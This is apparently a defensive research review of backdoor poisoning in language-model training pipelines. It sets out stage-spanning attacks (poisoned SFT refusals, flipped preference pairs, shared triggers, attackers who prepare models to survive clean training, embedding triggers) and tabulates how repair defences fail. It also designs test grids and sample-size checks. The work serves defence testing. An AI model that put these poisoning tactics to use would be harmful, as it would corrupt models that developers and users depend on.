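Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference data taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which their backdoor had prevented. Hu and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same collection of safety data, but a preference for polite refusals has little to do with whether an agent runs a command. They also ran DPO at one fifth of the learning rate Sanderson and colleagues used.

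Reinforcement learning has a further weakness as a clean-up method, because it can penalise only what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears, the agent never takes the harmful action and so is never penalised for it. None of these studies varied only the content of the clean training, so the explanation remains an inference. A developer can still apply it by including in the clean-up data the tasks and actions that an attacker would most want to corrupt.

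### Poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues also tested later training that isn't clean. Their SFT set contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They poisoned some of these pairs by adding an ordinary English sentence as the trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the pairs, or 90 examples, gave an ASR of over 90% before any preference training. In the preference data, they added the same trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

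These are results for Qwen3-1.7B after DPO, measured on 250 harmful requests:

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs flipped | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the two stages than by using it all on one. The comparison is loose because the percentages can't be added to give a number of examples. The 0.5% is a share of 4,500 refusals, or only about 23 examples, while the other percentages refer to a different dataset. The table does show that SFT poison with no effect after clean DPO can still help an attacker who also reaches the preference data.

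With a reward model and PPO, 2% SFT poison and 5% flipped pairs, neither of which worked alone, together produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. Qwen3-1.7B resisted the combination, and measurements of how harmful its answers were showed almost no effect even with 10% of the pairs flipped. (The caption of one chart attributes a successful combination to this model, which contradicts the text, so the chart probably shows a larger one.)

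A company that tests each training stage separately could easily miss an attack that uses both SFT and preference data. Suppose one team poisons the SFT data as a test, runs clean preference training and finds no backdoor at the end. Another team starts with a clean SFT model, poisons the preference data and also finds no backdoor. Both teams would report that their stage was safe, although neither had tested an attacker who could reach both datasets. Such an attacker might be a contractor who supplies instructions and preference labels, or someone who contributes to two public collections.

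Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their main experiments don't show this, because the poisoned preference training replaced the clean training instead of following it. They came closer to a direct test on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-8B, where they ran poisoned SFT, clean DPO and then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return. Clean DPO seems to have removed it, or at least weakened it too much for that amount of reward-model poison to restore. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, persisted through PPO.

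The strong combinations also depended on using the same trigger at both stages. Two unconnected attackers would probably use different triggers, and in that case the later poison dominated. In the PPO experiment with different triggers, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the reward-model trigger had almost none. Tests should therefore prioritise a single attacker with access to several stages.

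### Defences against attacks from another phase

A defence may also face an attack that its designers didn't have in mind. In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested this with five pairings on Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 models of one to four billion parameters. Two pairings set repair methods against a jailbreaking backdoor planted through SFT. Antidote removes weights that appear to contribute to harmful answers. Safe LoRA adjusts an adapter's weights towards the direction in which safety training changed the original model. In the table, "Instruct" marks models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each cell gives the ASR before and after the repair.

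| Model | Antidote, with trigger | Antidote, without trigger | Safe LoRA, with trigger | Safe LoRA, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 100% |
| Llama 3B | 64% → 98% | 4% → 88% | 74% → 62% | 12% → 14% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 84% → 44% | 0% → 0% | 80% → 70% | 0% → 2% |
| Qwen 4B | 70% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 36% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 4% → 6% | 0% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

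Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so Safe LoRA's reductions on the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models amount to six and five prompts. Only Antidote's result on Llama 3B Instruct and Safe LoRA's on Qwen 4B are clearly larger than chance would explain. The last row is weak evidence about either repair because the backdoor hardly worked before repair. In the separate experiment with 50 refusals, the same attack on the same model started at 56%, so a single training run does not reliably predict how strong a backdoor will be.

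Antidote appears to do very badly on Llama 3B, but the cause is uncertain. Li and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so nonsense would count as a successful attack. Pruning may have made the model dangerous, or it may have made it produce nonsense.

The third pairing tested Safe LoRA against LoRATK, an attack that hides a backdoor in an adapter which the victim merges with a useful one. The ASR started between 90% and 96% and fell by at most four points. The fourth tested the prompt detector BEAT, which performed poorly, as described earlier. The fifth applied three hardening methods (Vaccine, BackdoorAlign and RepNoise) before the EmbedX attack changed the model's token embeddings. Across three models and three trigger words, the ASR was 100% in 24 of 27 cases and 98% in the others.

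The difference in phase that Li and colleagues emphasise may not have caused these failures. Their own classification puts both LoRATK and Safe LoRA in the post-tuning phase. Safe LoRA and Antidote also did badly against EmbedX, another post-tuning attack, and Safe LoRA removed the backdoor in only one of six cases. A better explanation is that EmbedX stores its trigger in the embeddings, while the two defences alter other weights. To predict whether a defence will work, a tester therefore needs to know which part of the model the attack changed as well as when the defence acts. None of the five pairings included poisoned preference data.

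### Building the test grid

A pipeline owner can combine these lessons in a grid with a row for each place where poison could enter and a column for each defence. Consider a developer who downloads a model, trains it with SFT, DPO and RLVR, and then quantizes it. The developer wants to test a filter on SFT data and a repair of the weights after RLVR. The rows would be:

| Where the testers plant poison | When they measure the ASR |
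|---|---|
| Nowhere (control) | On arrival and after every training step and quantization |
| Downloaded model | On arrival and after SFT, DPO, RLVR and quantization |
| SFT examples | After SFT, DPO, RLVR and quantization |
| Preference pairs | After DPO, RLVR and quantization |
| RLVR problems | After RLVR and quantization |
| SFT examples and preference pairs, same trigger | After SFT, DPO, RLVR and quantization |

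The testers run every row with no defence, with each defence alone and with both. They measure the attack success rate (ASR) right after the weight repair and again after any further training of the repaired model. Three training runs per row are a sensible minimum, because the final ASR ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% among Hu and colleagues' three 1.7-billion-parameter models, even though the amount of poison was the same.

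Testers don't need to train a new model for every cell, because they can apply the weight repair to models they have already trained. Six rows, each with and without the data filter and with three runs per setting, require 36 training runs. Hu and colleagues used about 100 GPU-hours in total for SFT, DPO and RLVR on a 4-billion-parameter model, so the grid would take roughly 3,600 GPU-hours at that size. Rows with the same early steps can share models, which reduces the total. Testing poisoned pretraining data takes much more compute, since pretraining the same model took about 1,700 GPU-hours per run.

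The people who configure the defence should not know the trigger, its type or what it makes the model do. Otherwise they may choose settings that work only for that backdoor. A separate group can plant the backdoors and include some clean models among the poisoned ones. After the defence has run, this group should test both the exact trigger and near misses, because *Sleeper Agents* found that training can suppress the response to one but not the other. They should also look for reactions other than the original harmful action, since Huang and colleagues found that removing that action from agents doesn't always remove the model's ability to recognise the trigger.

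Some of the planted backdoors should come from an attacker who knows the defence, because this can change the result considerably. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the ASR after SFT was 74% when the attacker had prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand clean training, compared with 20% without that preparation. The prepared model's ASR after reinforcement learning was 76%. The attacker had not seen the developer's training data, and the prepared and unprepared models each solved 9% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a single backdoor that withstood all seven defences they tested.

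Testers should measure clean behaviour whenever they measure the ASR. For an assistant, this means measuring how well it does ordinary tasks, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how often it does what the attacker wants when no trigger is present. They should also apply the defence to the clean control, to separate damage done by the defence from damage done by the poison. With Antidote on Llama 3B, the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts shrank from 60 points to 10. The repair worked by that measure alone, but the model now refused almost no harmful requests.

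A test backdoor can also be unrealistically crude. The 30-billion-parameter model used by Zhan and colleagues solved 33.7% of the benchmark tasks before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A buyer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop. Clean training might also affect a less damaging backdoor differently.

### How many prompts to use

Suppose a tester tries 100 triggered prompts after a repair and the backdoor never activates. If the true ASR is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{100}$. The largest ASR that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

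$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3.0\%$$

For other numbers of prompts, dividing 3 by the number gives a good approximation.

| Triggered prompts, no successes | Highest plausible ASR |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zero successes in Li and colleagues' 50 prompts are therefore compatible with an ASR of nearly 6%. This limit applies only to the trigger and kind of prompt tested.

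Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a later training step changed anything. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in a task, the attack success rate of their 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 prompts, that is a difference of six successes. If training had changed nothing, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in seven. The researchers say they don't know whether the increase would recur.

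In a large grid, some cells will look safe by chance. If 60 cells each had a true ASR of 3% and the tester used 100 prompts per cell, about three cells would show no successful attacks. Reporting only the best cells would then make the defence look better than it is. It is better to choose the most important cells in advance and use new prompts to retest any cell where the defence appears to work.

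Testing more prompts gives a better estimate of the average ASR than repeating attempts on the same prompts. With the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models produced the attacker's command in 1.8% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, about 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The successes were concentrated on certain prompts, so 32 attempts on each of 100 prompts provide much less information about the average ASR than one attempt on each of 3,200 different prompts would.
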